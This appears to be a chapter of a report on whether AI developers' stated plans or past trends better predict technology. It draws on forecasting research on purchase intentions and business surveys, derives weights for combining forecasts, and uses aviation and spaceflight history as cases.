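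### Cheap and costly statements

Developers have reasons to say things they may not mean. Ambitious targets can attract investors and recruits, and a benevolent stated purpose can reassure customers worried about their jobs and legislators considering restrictions. Asking a carmaker how fast its cars will be in five years is more sensible than asking a tobacco company how safe cigarettes are, because the carmaker's engineers know what they are working on. But the carmaker still gains from exaggerating.

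Regular exaggeration would be manageable. If a company always announced things two years too early, forecasters could add two years, though the missed dates would have to be that consistent. The harder case is a statement that the company would make whatever it intended. Bayes' rule shows why:

$$\frac{P(\text{act}\mid\text{statement})}{P(\text{no act}\mid\text{statement})}=\frac{P(\text{act})}{P(\text{no act})}\times\frac{P(\text{statement}\mid\text{act})}{P(\text{statement}\mid\text{no act})}$$

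The last fraction measures how strong the statement is as evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a 50% chance that a developer will concentrate on tools that assist workers. If 90% of developers with that plan would announce it, and 80% of those without it would also announce it, the announcement raises the probability only to 53%. If only 10% of those without the plan would announce it, the probability rises to 90%. A statement is *cheap*, like the "cheap talk" of states, when this fraction is close to one.

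*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) lists "fakeability" among the things to consider about a signal, meaning how difficult it is to send the signal without doing the thing it stands for. A *costly* statement is hard to fake because an insincere developer would lose by making it. If being believed is worth $B$ to a company, and $c$ is what the statement costs it, then only sincere companies will make the statement when

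$$c_{\text{sincere}} < B < c_{\text{insincere}}$$

An expensive action can reveal a company's intentions if it would cost an insincere company more than a sincere one. Suppose OpenAI wrote into its contracts that customers who used its models to replace staff would lose access. That would cost relatively little to a company that wanted to sell assistive tools, and a great deal to one that planned to sell automation. An advertising campaign about helping workers costs both the same, so it mainly shows that they can afford advertising. An action that costs both the same can still be informative if the sincere company cares more about the result. Game Theory 101's *How can highly resolved actors convince others about how much they care* describes this case.

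In a 2023 brief on AI, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguished four ways in which a signal can be costly:

- *Tying hands* means making a public promise that is embarrassing or expensive to break, for example to test models before release.
- *Sunk costs* are costs that the sender accepts from the start, such as a large investment in testing facilities.
- *Installment costs* fall due in the future, as with continuing verification of AI systems or of how data centres use their chips.
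- *Reducible costs* come at the beginning, but the sender can recover some of them later. CSET's examples include investment in models that are easier to interpret.

Public promises, sunk costs and installment costs should deserve different amounts of trust over ten years. A public promise is only as strong as the penalty for breaking it. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, presumably because it expected keeping the pledge to hurt it more than abandoning it. Sunk costs can't be withdrawn, but they only show what a company wanted when it paid them. Installment costs are paid over time, so a forecaster can keep checking whether the company is still paying.

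This distinction answers only part of the objection. The statements that AI developers back with the most money are about building more computing power, and a forecaster who follows capability trends already expects more capable systems. Forecasters most need help predicting what kind of systems developers will build and how those systems will be used, because trends are weaker evidence there. On those questions, developers mostly offer stated purposes, which commit them to little. Spending plans can still add something to a trend. If several developers cancelled data centres that they had already begun paying for, that would be a sign of slower progress before it appeared in benchmark results.

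### Beliefs about history

Developers also base some of their expectations on trends. Sam Altman has written of "Moore's Law for everything", meaning that technological progress in general follows an exponential curve. When a developer who believes this announces a target, the target is partly an extrapolation from past trends.

Fisher and Severini compared the arguments of people who expect AI to transform society with those of sceptics. They concluded that the two sides disagree less about AI systems than about the history of technology and how technology changes. They identified three questions behind the technical arguments: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and whether innovation tends to accelerate, keep a steady pace or stagnate.

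The long dispute between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis is about the third. Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but thinks that a new one always takes over, so that progress as a whole stays exponential. Modis thinks that progress as a whole is the first part of an S-curve, which levels off too. A standard S-curve has the form

$$y(t)=\frac{K}{1+e^{-r(t-t_0)}}$$

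where $K$ is the ceiling, $r$ the early growth rate and $t_0$ the date at which growth is halfway to the ceiling. Far below the ceiling it is nearly the same as the exponential $K e^{r(t-t_0)}$. When $y$ has reached 5% of $K$, the S-curve is still only 5% below the exponential, and ordinary measurement error can hide a difference of that size. A forecaster has to bring in a view about ceilings from somewhere else. Developers' statements don't supply it, because a company can sincerely plan to build something that turns out to be impossible.

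Fisher and Severini slightly overstate the case when they describe their three questions as beyond scientific proof. Some forecasts that rest on the answers fail soon enough for us to learn from them. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72% of people, but in the United States it has since passed 90%. That result corrects one estimated ceiling but doesn't settle the general question, and neither developers' statements nor measurements have settled it for AI in the 2030s.

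They also point out that belief in inevitable progress is self-reinforcing, because companies and governments that expect someone to build human-level AI have a strong reason to try to be first. If such AI does become inevitable, they write, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. The chip makers Flamm describes kept to Moore's timetable for much the same reason, but they had years of evidence that the timetable worked, and human-level AI has no comparable record.

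## What forecasting research finds when plans are compared with trends

Researchers can't yet check plans for human-level AI against outcomes, but they can check plans for car sales and railway freight. They have asked people what they expected to buy, sell or ship, then compared the answers with what happened and with forecasts based only on past figures. The comparisons cover months rather than decades, and most of the people surveyed had less to gain from exaggerating than an AI developer has. Even so, these studies are the most direct evidence on whether plans or trends predict better.

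### Car buyers and phone customers

Most early studies of buying intentions only checked whether people who said they would buy something bought it more often than other people did. That doesn't show that intentions improve forecasts, because last year's sales might have predicted this year's just as well. Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar (2000), in *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services*, tested intentions against past sales directly. Their four data sets covered French car purchases from 1977 to 1988, American car purchases in the early 1960s and in the late 1980s, and American wireless phone subscriptions from 1993 to 1996. In each case, researchers asked people how likely they were to buy within some period and later checked which of them had.

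The answers needed correcting first, because people as a group overstate or understate what they will buy. The simplest of the four corrections was

$$\text{buyers}_t = \text{mean intention}_t - \text{bias}_{t-1}$$

where the bias is the gap between intentions and purchases in the period before. Suppose last year's answers implied that 30% of households would buy a car and only 20% did. If this year's answers imply 33%, the forecast is 23%. The other methods allow the correction to differ between people who said they would buy and people who said they wouldn't. All four use past purchases, so the contest was really between past sales alone and past sales *plus* intentions.

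The rival forecast added half of any established growth to last period's sales. Car sales had no significant trend, so for cars the forecast repeated the last figure. In the table, 1.00 means the error was the same size as that of a no-change forecast.

| Data | Forecast distance | Number of forecasts | Error from past sales alone | Error from intentions, averaging the methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
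| French cars | 14 months | 10 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| American cars, 1960s | 12 months | 4 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| American cars, 1980s | 6 months | 3 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Wireless services | 2 months | 24 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Wireless services | 6 months | 8 | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| Wireless services | 12 months | 4 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

Forecasts based on intentions were more accurate than extrapolation every time, and the averaged intentions forecasts had errors about a third smaller. Averaging accounted for little of that improvement, since the average was only 5.5% more accurate than a typical single method. The average also excluded the extrapolation, so this result does not test combining a plan with a separate trend forecast. In the French data, about 20% of households bought a car each year. Extrapolation missed the number of buyers by about 3.3%, and the averaged intentions forecasts missed it by 2.3%.

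The main weakness of this test for forecasting AI is that the data had little trend to extrapolate. Car sales went up and down around a fairly steady level, whereas AI capability has mostly risen. Wireless subscriptions did grow, but Armstrong and colleagues tested only a forecast that extended half of that growth, following earlier research that favoured caution.

An earlier study by Lee, Elango and Schnaars had found that trends predicted car and house sales better than intentions did. To find out why the results differed, Armstrong and colleagues applied each study's method to the other's data. Whichever method they used, intentions beat trends on the Armstrong data and lost on the earlier data. They suspect the earlier survey was at fault. It offered only "yes", "no" and "maybe" as answers, reached about 3,000 households a month, and never asked the same households later what they had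 bought, so the sales figures came from industry sources. This explanation seems plausible, though they couldn't confirm it. If they are right, the good result for intentions depends on asking the same people the same careful question every year. Nobody does that with AI developers, so forecasters have to collect developers' intentions from interviews and blog posts.

### Factory managers and railway shippers

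A company's forecast of its own sales is partly a plan and partly a guess about its customers, so it resembles a developer's forecast more than a pure statement of intent. In 2016 the US Census Bureau asked factory managers for five possible values of their 2017 shipments, from lowest to highest, with a probability for each. The law required an answer, and about 35,000 factories gave usable responses to the wider survey. Bloom, Davis and colleagues later compared the forecasts with actual shipments in *Business-Level Expectations and Uncertainty* (2020).

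Across 25,000 factories, the managers' forecasts alone explained only 5.0% of the variation in growth between 2015 and 2017. A statistical model that used past growth in shipments, employment and investment, along with facts about how each factory was run, explained even less, at 2.3%.

The managers' forecasts also exaggerated the differences between factories. When one manager predicted growth one percentage point higher than another did, actual growth was only 0.42 points higher on average. Because that figure is below one half, the forecasts had larger squared errors on average than predicting the true average growth for every factory would have had, although nobody knew that average in advance. Some of this reflects inaccurate reporting. When Bloom and colleagues gave more weight to factories whose survey answers matched their other official returns, the figure rose to 0.89 and the share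 of variation explained rose to 29%.

The managers were much too confident. The standard deviation of a typical manager's own forecast was about 9 percentage points, but the standard deviation of the errors was about 40. Managers who gave wider ranges did make larger errors, so their stated uncertainty was informative even though it was too low. *Surveying Business Uncertainty* (2019), based on a monthly survey of American executives, also reports that expectations predict a firm's growth over the next year and that stated uncertainty predicts the size of the error.

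Railway shippers did worse. From 1927, the firms behind most American rail freight told the railways how many freight cars they would need in the next quarter, answering about six weeks before it began. Modigliani and Sauerlender (1955), in *Economic Expectations and Plans of Firms in Relation to Short-term Forecasting*, compared these forecasts with a rule that anyone could apply:

$$\hat{A}_t = A_{t-4}\times\frac{A_{t-1}}{A_{t-5}}$$

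Here $A_t$ is the number of carloads in quarter $t$. If last quarter's carloads were 5% above those of a year earlier, the rule gives a forecast for next quarter that is also 5% above a year earlier. For manufactured goods between 1927 and 1941, the shippers' average error was 10.0% and the rule's was 8.3%. For lumber, the errors were 15.2% and 9.8%.

When shipments were falling, the shippers overestimated them by 16% on average, and when shipments were rising, they underestimated them by 5%. They were probably slow to notice change, rather than exaggerating to avoid running short of freight cars, because their average error was zero in quarters when shipments were steady. The rule also relied on past data, but it lagged behind events less than their forecasts did.

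Other business surveys from the late 1940s gave mixed results. Forecasts from small and medium-sized firms interviewed by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet were also less accurate than extrapolation. Executives who answered *Fortune* magazine's postal survey were more accurate than extrapolation in four of five kinds of business, and their errors for durable goods were 23% smaller. Only about 1% of the *Fortune* respondents declined to predict their own firm's sales, compared with 20–30% in the Dun & Bradstreet interviews. Modigliani and Sauerlender suspected that mainly people with definite views had replied to the magazine. If that explains the difference, a plan that a company volunteers may predict its results better than one it gives only when asked. AI developers volunteer their plans, but they also have more reason than survey respondents to try to impress readers.

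Sellers predicted better than the past record in the factory study and worse in the railway study, but the two studies tested different kinds of knowledge. Bloom and colleagues asked which factories would grow faster than others, and a manager who has just signed a large contract knows something about that. The railway study covered total shipments, which rose and fell with the whole economy, and few shippers can have known when a recession would start. The factory managers were no better at predicting the overall change. As a group they expected 2.8% growth, but shipments fell by 1.7% after American manufacturing slowed.

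If AI developers are similar, their statements should help most in predicting differences between companies, such as which one will release a video model first, and least in predicting anything that affects every company at once, such as a chip shortage or a general failure of current training methods. Long-run forecasts depend heavily on these shared factors.

### When people don't do what they said

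In *The Value of Anticipations Data in Forecasting National Product*, the economist Arthur Okun (1960) wrote that how well plans predict depends on whether people have a definite plan and report it accurately, whether they have the power to carry it out, and whether they are likely to revise it. A household that plans to buy a car can usually find one for sale, but a household that expects a higher income needs an employer to agree.

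Armstrong and colleagues use a longer list, from Armstrong's earlier work. Intentions are useful for prediction when:

1. the event matters to the people concerned;
2. they have a plan;
3. they can carry it out;
4. new information is unlikely to change the plan before the date of the forecast;
5. the answers come from the person who decides;
6. that person reports truthfully.

AI developers' statements clearly meet the first condition and often the second and fifth. The sixth raises the problem of cheap talk. Whether they meet the third depends on the statement. A developer that has the money can build a data centre or refuse a customer, but it can't decide to have an automated researcher, because the research may fail. The fourth condition is the hardest to meet over ten years. Armstrong and colleagues thought it was reasonable to assume for car buyers over one year, but doubtful for wireless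 customers because the service was changing so fast.

Morwitz (2012), in *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and their Behavior*, reviewed about sixty years of research on why buyers depart from their intentions. Buyers may lose their jobs or need to repair the roof, the manufacturer may delay the new model, early reviews may be bad, or interest rates may rise. Most of these events are outside the buyer's control. The factors she lists as affecting how well intentions predict purchases include the type of product, people's experience with what they are planning, and the time between asking them about their intentions and the purchase. A longer wait leaves more time for such events to happen.

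People also buy things they had no plan to buy. In many studies, people without a plan account for most purchases because there are so many of them. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 households plan to buy a car and half of them do. If only one in ten of the other 900 buys one, there are 90 unplanned purchases and 50 planned ones. A forecast based on intentions can therefore be good for the people who have a plan and still leave out most purchases. A forecaster who listed only the AI products that developers had announced for the next decade would probably also leave out most of what was released.

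Correcting for such errors is harder when the product is new. The methods of Armstrong and colleagues need a history of intentions and purchases to estimate how many intentions become sales. A new product has no such history, so companies borrow rates from similar products. Hsiao, Sun and Morwitz (2002), in *The role of stated intentions in new product purchase forecasting*, found that intentions predicted purchases well when combined with other information about the buyers, but needed a conversion scale. They also recommend asking buyers for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. An automated AI researcher is a new product in this sense because no company has announced one and then delivered it, so any conversion rate has to come from easier targets.

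### Technology forecasts over longer periods

Studies of technology cover longer forecast horizons, in one case 33 years, but they compare trends with expert opinion rather than with the intentions of the people building the technology. An expert who predicts the price of solar panels hasn't promised to achieve it and may have no influence over it. These studies therefore provide some evidence about trends as a forecasting method but little about developers' plans.

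*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tests two kinds of forecasts of what six energy technologies would cost in 2019. Some came from structured interviews with experts. The others were made retrospectively, from various past years, by extending cost trends under two rules. Under Moore's law, in its general form, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, and under Wright's law it falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. The trend forecasts were closer to the actual costs, and their stated ranges included the actual costs much more often.

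Both kinds of forecast were too pessimistic about nearly every technology. Meng and colleagues think this is probably because policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector. Forecasters couldn't have learned from past costs that governments were about to spend more on renewable energy. Officials may have known, so studying government plans might have helped forecasters correct the trend in the right direction, but the study didn't test this.

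Plans can also provide inputs for a trend forecast. Wright's law predicts cost from production, so forecasters who use it need an estimate of future production, which they can base on planned factories. Similarly, forecasters could use spending plans for AI data centres to estimate future computing power, and then predict capability from that estimate.

Experts can also help forecast costs by rating technologies instead of predicting the costs themselves. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising. Researchers then use the ratings to choose a learning rate from the record of similar technologies. In tests on onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped 83–100% with actual costs. Perhaps forecasters should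 likewise ask AI developers more about what they are building and buying, and less about when human-level AI will arrive.

Choosing a trend also takes judgement. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of machines that make hydrogen from water, found that reasonable versions of the learning model gave materially different cost projections even with the same learning rate. The versions can differ, for example, in whether experience with one design lowers the cost of another. Researchers also test trends less often than the popularity of trends might suggest. For *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2023), Tsai, Berleant and colleagues began with 5,498 articles and read 327 in full. Only 25 described their methods and data clearly and checked their forecasts against data not used to fit them. Tsai and colleagues report that no method is generally accepted as the best.

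Whether a forecast is about if something will happen or when may matter more than whether it comes from experts or trends. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested whether nine features of a forecast affected its accuracy. Only the method and the forecast distance had a statistically significant effect, with quantitative methods and shorter distances doing better. But a larger number of the events predicted by experts did happen. Fye and colleagues take this to mean that experts are better at predicting if something will occur and quantitative methods are better at predicting when. That may be too generous to the experts, who could have picked safer events to predict. Bick and Potter reached a similar conclusion about political leaders, trusting their aims more than their timetables.

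In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel grade the list, and the panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and on time. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, graded the same list himself and found that 49% of the innovations had clearly happened and another 25% had come close.

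Albright attributes the success of the computing forecasts to trends that were already visible in 1967 and that continued, as computers got steadily better and cheaper. This is encouraging for anyone who extrapolates AI capability, because the forecasts looked far ahead and computing is closely related to AI. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though they couldn't explain why. But Kahn and Wiener's 100 forecasts are a single list covering nine fields, with an average of only eleven per field, so grading a few differently could change a field's score a good deal. Albright also found his explanation after he knew the results, whereas someone forecasting in 1967 would have needed to know which trends would last.

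### How much weight to give each

Okun advised forecasters to use plans as a complement to other data, not a substitute for them. A little algebra gives the right proportions, at least in a simple case. Suppose a forecaster has two predicted dates for the same event, one from a developer's target and one from a trend, and neither is early or late on average. Let $I$ be the standard deviation of the error in the intention's date, $T$ the standard deviation of the error in the trend's date, and $r$ the correlation between the two errors. If the forecaster gives the intention a weight $w$ and the trend the rest, the variance of the combined error is

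$$V = w^2I^2 + (1-w)^2T^2 + 2w(1-w)\,rIT$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives the weight that makes this as small as possible:

$$w^{*} = \frac{T^2 - rIT}{I^2 + T^2 - 2rIT}$$

If, to use invented figures, $I$ is 4 years and $T$ is 2 years, and the errors are unrelated, so that $r = 0$, the best weight on the intention is $4/20$, or 0.2. With a target of 2031 and a trend date of 2036, the combined forecast is 2035. Its typical error is about 1.8 years, compared with 2 for the trend alone, so adding a source that is half as accurate still helps a little.

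Armstrong and colleagues recommend equal weights unless there is a strong case for something else. That is sensible when nobody knows which source is better. In this example, however, equal weights give a typical error of 2.2 years, which is worse than using the trend alone. When the errors are unrelated, equal weights beat the trend alone only if $I$ is less than about 1.7 times $T$.

The best weight depends as much on the correlation between the errors as on accuracy. At $r = 0.25$ the weight on the intention falls to 0.125, and at $r = 0.5$ it is zero. Above 0.5 it is negative, so a target earlier than the trend date would move the forecast slightly later than that date. Few people would, or should, trust their estimate of $r$ enough to make that adjustment. In the French car data, the correlations between the errors of the different intentions methods ranged from −0.78 to 0.99.

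### Targets taken from the trend

To see why the target gets no weight at $r = 0.5$, suppose a developer's planners read a date off the same chart everyone else uses, then move it for reasons unrelated to the technology, such as a funding round. The target's error is then the trend's error plus unrelated noise. Whatever the size of the noise, the correlation between the two errors is exactly $T/I$, which is 0.5 here. The formula gives the target no weight because the target contains no information about the technology that isn't already in the chart.

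A forecaster who doesn't realise this will count the trend twice. They would treat the two dates as unrelated, give the target a weight of 0.2, and expect a typical error of 1.8 years. They would be too confident, because the typical error would really be about 2.1 years, slightly worse than if they had used the trend alone.

Collecting targets from more developers only partly reduces the error. If five developers all started from the same chart and each added unrelated noise, averaging their targets would remove much of the noise and lower the typical error from 4 years to about 2.5. No number of developers could bring it below 2 years, because they all share the trend's error. Their agreement would therefore be closer to one forecast repeated five times than to five independent forecasts. Okun similarly argued that business people influence one another's views on the economy too much for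 a consensus in surveys of those views to be reliable.

Most real targets probably fall in between. A company that bases its date on a trend chart may also adjust it because it knows its latest training method has failed, and that adjustment is new information. Asking how far a target departs from the trend, and why, is therefore better than averaging the two dates. A target a year earlier than the trend might deserve some weight if the company has just secured twice the computing power the trend implies, and hardly any if the company is about to sell shares.

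### Removing the bias first

The formula assumes that neither forecast is early or late on average, which may well be untrue of targets. If a company's targets are typically three years too early, giving them a weight of 0.2 makes the combined forecast about seven months too early, and giving them half the weight makes it a year and a half too early. The remedy, also used for car buyers, is to measure the bias in earlier statements and remove it before combining the forecasts. A standard correction will not work, because Fye and colleagues found that technology forecasts were as likely to place an event too late as too early.

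A short record makes the correction uncertain, which should lower the weight. Suppose the company has four earlier targets, with errors that have a standard deviation of 4 years. The estimate of the average error is then uncertain by $4/\sqrt{4}$, or 2 years. After the correction, $I$ is $\sqrt{4^2+2^2}$, about 4.5 years, and the best weight drops from 0.2 to about 0.17. This assumes the bias stays the same, which is doubtful. Sun and Morwitz (2010) warn in *Stated intentions and purchase behavior* that buyers' intentions often contain systematic biases and also change over time. A company can become more cautious after an embarrassing miss, or less cautious when a rival overtakes it.

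For ten-year forecasts of AI, nobody knows $I$, $T$ or $r$. Developers' dated targets and surveys of AI forecasters can supply rough values for two or three years ahead, but those values may grow at different rates. Because errors in a doubling time compound, a trend that is twice as accurate as a target at two years may be no more accurate at ten. If both errors had grown to six years and were unrelated, the best weight on the intention would be one half.

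## What aviation and spaceflight show

Some aerospace forecasts are old enough to compare with what happened ten, twenty or fifty years later. Throughout the twentieth century, governments and companies announced goals for flight with target dates, and engineers drew curves of its growth. To learn from a case, a forecaster has to know what people intended, what the trend implied at the time, what happened and why.

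### The aeroplane as a peacemaker

In June 1917, during the First World War, Orville Wright wrote that he and his brother Wilbur had expected their invention to make further wars "practically impossible." Discerning History's *How Airplanes Would Make War Impossible* (2015) reprints the letter with its archival reference. The brothers had thought governments would see that nobody could win by surprise any more, presumably because pilots would spot an army on the move, so no country would attack an equal if it could win only by wearing its enemy out. Orville still held a version of this view in the spring of 1917, when he told Harper's Magazine that the airplane would tend "to make war impossible," according to HistoryNet's account of the interview.

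The letter is a recollection written more than thirteen years after the first flight, so it is weak evidence of what the brothers intended in 1903. They did try to sell the machine to their government. In January 1905 they wrote to an Ohio congressman, whose staff forwarded the offer to the War Department, where officials took it for the work of a crank, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The First Airplane Offer* (2002). The offer doesn't contradict the hope, because anyone who believed that air scouts prevent surprise attacks would want armies to have them.

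The yearly gains in aircraft speed and range were no help in predicting whether governments would go to war. Orville's reasoning was half right. Aircraft did make surprise attacks harder, and the fighting on the Western Front did become a war of attrition, but governments kept fighting. The brothers understood an effect of their machine but misjudged how its users would respond to it.

Wilbur Wright misjudged when powered flight would arrive. Around 1901, dejected, he said it would take a thousand years, as If Anyone Builds It's *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* recounts, though he later remembered saying fifty. In 1903 the *New York Times* suggested one million to ten million years, and the brothers flew about two months later. Wilbur kept working despite his forecast, so his goal was a better guide to the outcome than his prediction. But we know in hindsight that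 the Wrights succeeded, and many other people who were trying to fly in 1901 never managed it.

### The Moon, then Mars

On 25 May 1961, President John F. Kennedy committed the United States to landing a man on the Moon and returning him to Earth before the end of the decade. The crew of Apollo 11 achieved this in July 1969. Kennedy's goal is the best aerospace example of a dated target that a forecaster should have believed. Funding increased almost at once. According to the Space Task Group's *The Post-Apollo Space Program* (1969), annual spending at NASA, the American space agency, rose to a peak of almost $6 billion, and 420,000 people worked for the agency and its contractors.

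What the trend implied depended on when one looked. In early 1958, *Look* magazine pooled scientists' opinions and put the first trip to the Moon in the last decade of the century. In January 1960 it asked again, and the new timetable had people in orbit by the end of 1961 and on the Moon between 1967 and 1969. Both dates were right, and the magazine printed them sixteen months before Kennedy's speech. (The two timetables appear in the introduction to Stine (1961), in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, an essay by a rocket engineer.)

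So a well-informed forecaster may have learned less from Kennedy's goal than it seems. Drago uses Apollo as evidence that governments can choose to get a technology generations early, and says it also gave the makers of integrated circuits a stable early market. The *Look* timetable makes it hard to credit Kennedy's speech alone, but it doesn't refute Drago, because the timetable's sources presumably already expected the United States and the Soviet Union to race, and the race was itself a choice.

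Eight weeks after the landing, the Space Task Group, a committee under Vice President Spiro Agnew, gave President Richard Nixon a plan for what to do next. Its members concluded that NASA could land people on Mars within 15 years. They offered three options:

- Option I would launch a crew to Mars in the mid-1980s and raise NASA's budget from about $4 billion to $8–10 billion by 1980.
- Option II would launch in 1986, with spending peaking at nearly $8 billion in the early 1980s.
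- Option III was the same as Option II but left the Mars mission undated.

NASA's *55 Years Ago* reports that Agnew and the head of NASA both recommended Option II. Past progress also suggested that people would soon reach Mars, since only twelve years separated the first satellite from the first crewed Moon landing. Both the plan and the trend were badly wrong as predictions, as nobody has been to Mars forty years after the date Option II set. Nixon thought the plans grandiose and far too expensive, and he chose none of the options. In January 1972 he approved the space shuttle, the only part of the plan he kept. NASA had hoped in early 1969 to have a twelve-person station in orbit by 1975, but the first piece of the International Space Station reached orbit in 1998.

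Anyone tracking the space programme's inputs as well as its achievements could have predicted the slowdown. NASA's budget peaked in 1966. By the time Agnew's committee reported, annual spending had fallen to about $4 billion and the workforce to about 190,000. In 1968, NASA's administrator had shut down production of the Saturn V, the only rocket able to take people to the Moon. The achievements continued until 1972 because Congress had already paid for most of the hardware, so a curve of achievements would show the change last. The committee also described the political reason for the change. Frustration at Soviet successes had helped win support for the Moon landing in 1961, and the committee wrote that it was no longer present.

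The two goals also differed in who stated them. Armstrong and colleagues require a statement of intent to come from the person who decides. Kennedy had the authority to ask Congress for the money, and he used it. Agnew's committee could only make recommendations, and it called Mars "a goal, not an immediate program commitment." A forecaster who treated both goals simply as American government plans would have given the Mars dates far too much weight.

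### Sixty shuttle flights a year

NASA intended the shuttle, a reusable winged spacecraft, to make trips to orbit routine and cheap. In March 1972 the agency planned 581 flights by 1990. A year later it gave the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, a new figure of 779. The shuttle had flown 38 times by the end of 1990. It flew 135 times in all from 1981 to 2011, or about four and a half times a year.

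NASA had a reason to predict many flights, because the shuttle cost so much to develop that it would save money only if it flew often. The expected savings rose from $5.2 billion in the 1972 estimate to about $16 billion in the 1973 estimate. Past launches implied far fewer flights. White House budget officials objected at the time that everything NASA and the Air Force had launched from 1964 to 1969 would have filled only 51 shuttle flights. That is an average of 8.5 a year, from a period when NASA had more money. The shuttle flew nine times in 1985, its busiest year.

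The Space Shuttle's costs exceeded forecasts by a similar margin. In 1976 NASA expected an average flight to cost about $50 million in 1992 dollars, according to GAO's *Space Shuttle* (1991). The eight flights of fiscal 1991 cost about $358 million each. The policy researcher Roger Pielke put the average at about $1.5 billion per flight, counting all of the programme's spending (Michigan Public, 2011).

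The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident explained why the flight rate stayed low. By 1985 NASA had reduced its goal to 24 flights a year, but it hadn't provided the people or equipment to reach it. NASA never met this goal, and pursuing it strained the program. The two simulators could train crews for at most 12 to 15 flights a year, and spare parts ran short. One satellite owner's request for a later launch disrupted the cargo of four flights, and many contractors at the launch site worked 72 hours a week or more. In January 1986 Challenger broke up after launch, killing its crew of seven. The commission thought that pressure to keep to the schedule might at times have obscured engineering concerns.

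In 1991 NASA and GAO disagreed about the future flight rate, and the disagreement is about as clean a contest between a plan and a measured record as aerospace has to offer. NASA was now planning for ten flights a year and called that realistic. GAO started from how long the shuttle had been taking to prepare. If $N$ orbiters are in service and each launches once every $d$ days, then

$$\text{flights per year}=\frac{365\,N}{d}$$

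NASA had four orbiters, but the National Research Council expected only three to be available at a time. Preparation on the ground had averaged about 160 days since the accident. Adding about ten days for the flight makes $d$ about 170 days, so the formula gives 6.4 flights a year with three orbiters and 8.6 with four. Sixty flights a year would have required each of the four orbiters to launch every 24 days. GAO's more detailed calculation gave seven or eight flights a year, unless NASA cut the preparation time to its goal of 98 days. From 1992 to 1997 the shuttle flew seven or eight times every year, and it never flew ten times in a year.

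In 2005 Pielke forecast the number of remaining shuttle flights by combining the shuttle's past flight rate with the government's plan to retire it after 2010. He assumed four flights a year, close to the past average, which gave 22 more flights and a total of 134, according to *Total Tally of Shuttle Fleet Costs Exceed Initial Estimates*. NASA flew exactly 22 more, though the last three flew in 2011. The total was 135, so his starting count seems to have been one short. He couldn't have used the past rate alone to predict when the government would end the programme.

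### Reusable rockets and Elon Musk's dates

When Elon Musk founded the rocket company SpaceX in 2002, the price of putting a kilogram into orbit had been roughly flat for three decades. A forecaster extrapolating from that trend would have expected little change. Earlier attempts at reusability gave even less reason for optimism, since the shuttle had made launches more expensive, and Rotary Rocket and Kistler Aerospace had both promised reusable rockets in the 1990s without reaching orbit. SpaceX landed the first stage of a Falcon 9 rocket in 2015, flew a used one again in 2017, and now reuses them routinely.

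NASA's *Space Shuttle* (1972) gives the shuttle's design payload as 29,500 kilograms. At $1.5 billion a flight, that is roughly $51,000 per kilogram. SpaceX has advertised Falcon 9 launches for about $70 million, and the rocket carries around 17,000 kilograms when its first stage is recovered, which is about $4,000 per kilogram. This comparison favours SpaceX, because the shuttle also carried astronauts and its figure includes development costs. In 1976 NASA promised shuttle flights at $50 million each, which after inflation is also roughly $4,000 per kilogram. NASA's intention predicted the future of rockets quite well, but another organisation achieved it with a different design, about four decades late.

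Musk has been less successful at predicting dates for Mars missions than at building rockets. In June 2016, Fortune reported that he planned to launch people to Mars in 2024. The following year he presented a fuller schedule, in which two cargo ships would land in 2022 and four more ships, two carrying people, would leave in 2024. He called the 2022 date "aspirational," according to The Planetary Society's *SpaceX CEO Elon Musk updates Mars colonization plans* (2017).

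SpaceX was spending money on this plan. *Revised SpaceX Plan To Beat NASA Human Missions To Mars* (Cowing, 2018) quotes Musk as saying that the company had ordered tooling for the main tanks and was putting up a factory. The spending was good evidence that SpaceX would build the rocket, now called Starship, which it did, but poor evidence that it would meet the date. Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, according to *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old* (Jones, 2026), and one of its engines shut down on the way. It still has to demonstrate major capabilities before it can go to the Moon or Mars, and SpaceX has shifted its attention towards the Moon, where NASA may use Starship to land astronauts as early as 2028.

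In 2017 forecasters had no series of Mars landings to extrapolate, but they could compare Musk's earlier target dates with what happened. SpaceX had first planned to fly its Falcon Heavy rocket around 2013. In June 2016 Fortune reported that a test was expected that year, and the rocket finally flew in February 2018. Adding those five years of delay to the 2022 date for the Mars cargo mission gives 2027. Practical opportunities to launch to Mars come only about every 26 months. After the one in late 2026, the next is around the end of 2028, so even the corrected date now looks too early.

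### The speed curve

In 1953, members of the US Air Force's research office plotted the highest speed people had reached by each year. Stine described the result in his 1961 essay. A person on horseback could reach about 30 miles per hour. Trains went from 10 miles per hour in 1830 to a claimed 128 in 1905, and aeroplanes from 30 in 1903 to twice the speed of sound by the early 1950s. The speed of each kind of vehicle rose quickly and then levelled off, but by then a faster kind had arrived, so the curve through all of them kept getting steeper.

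The officers extended the curve and predicted that something would reach orbital speed late in 1957. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on 4 October 1957. That is remarkably accurate for a four-year forecast, though the account comes from an enthusiast writing afterwards. The officers weren't neutral either, since they had drawn the curve to convince people that space flight was coming and that the Air Force should act.

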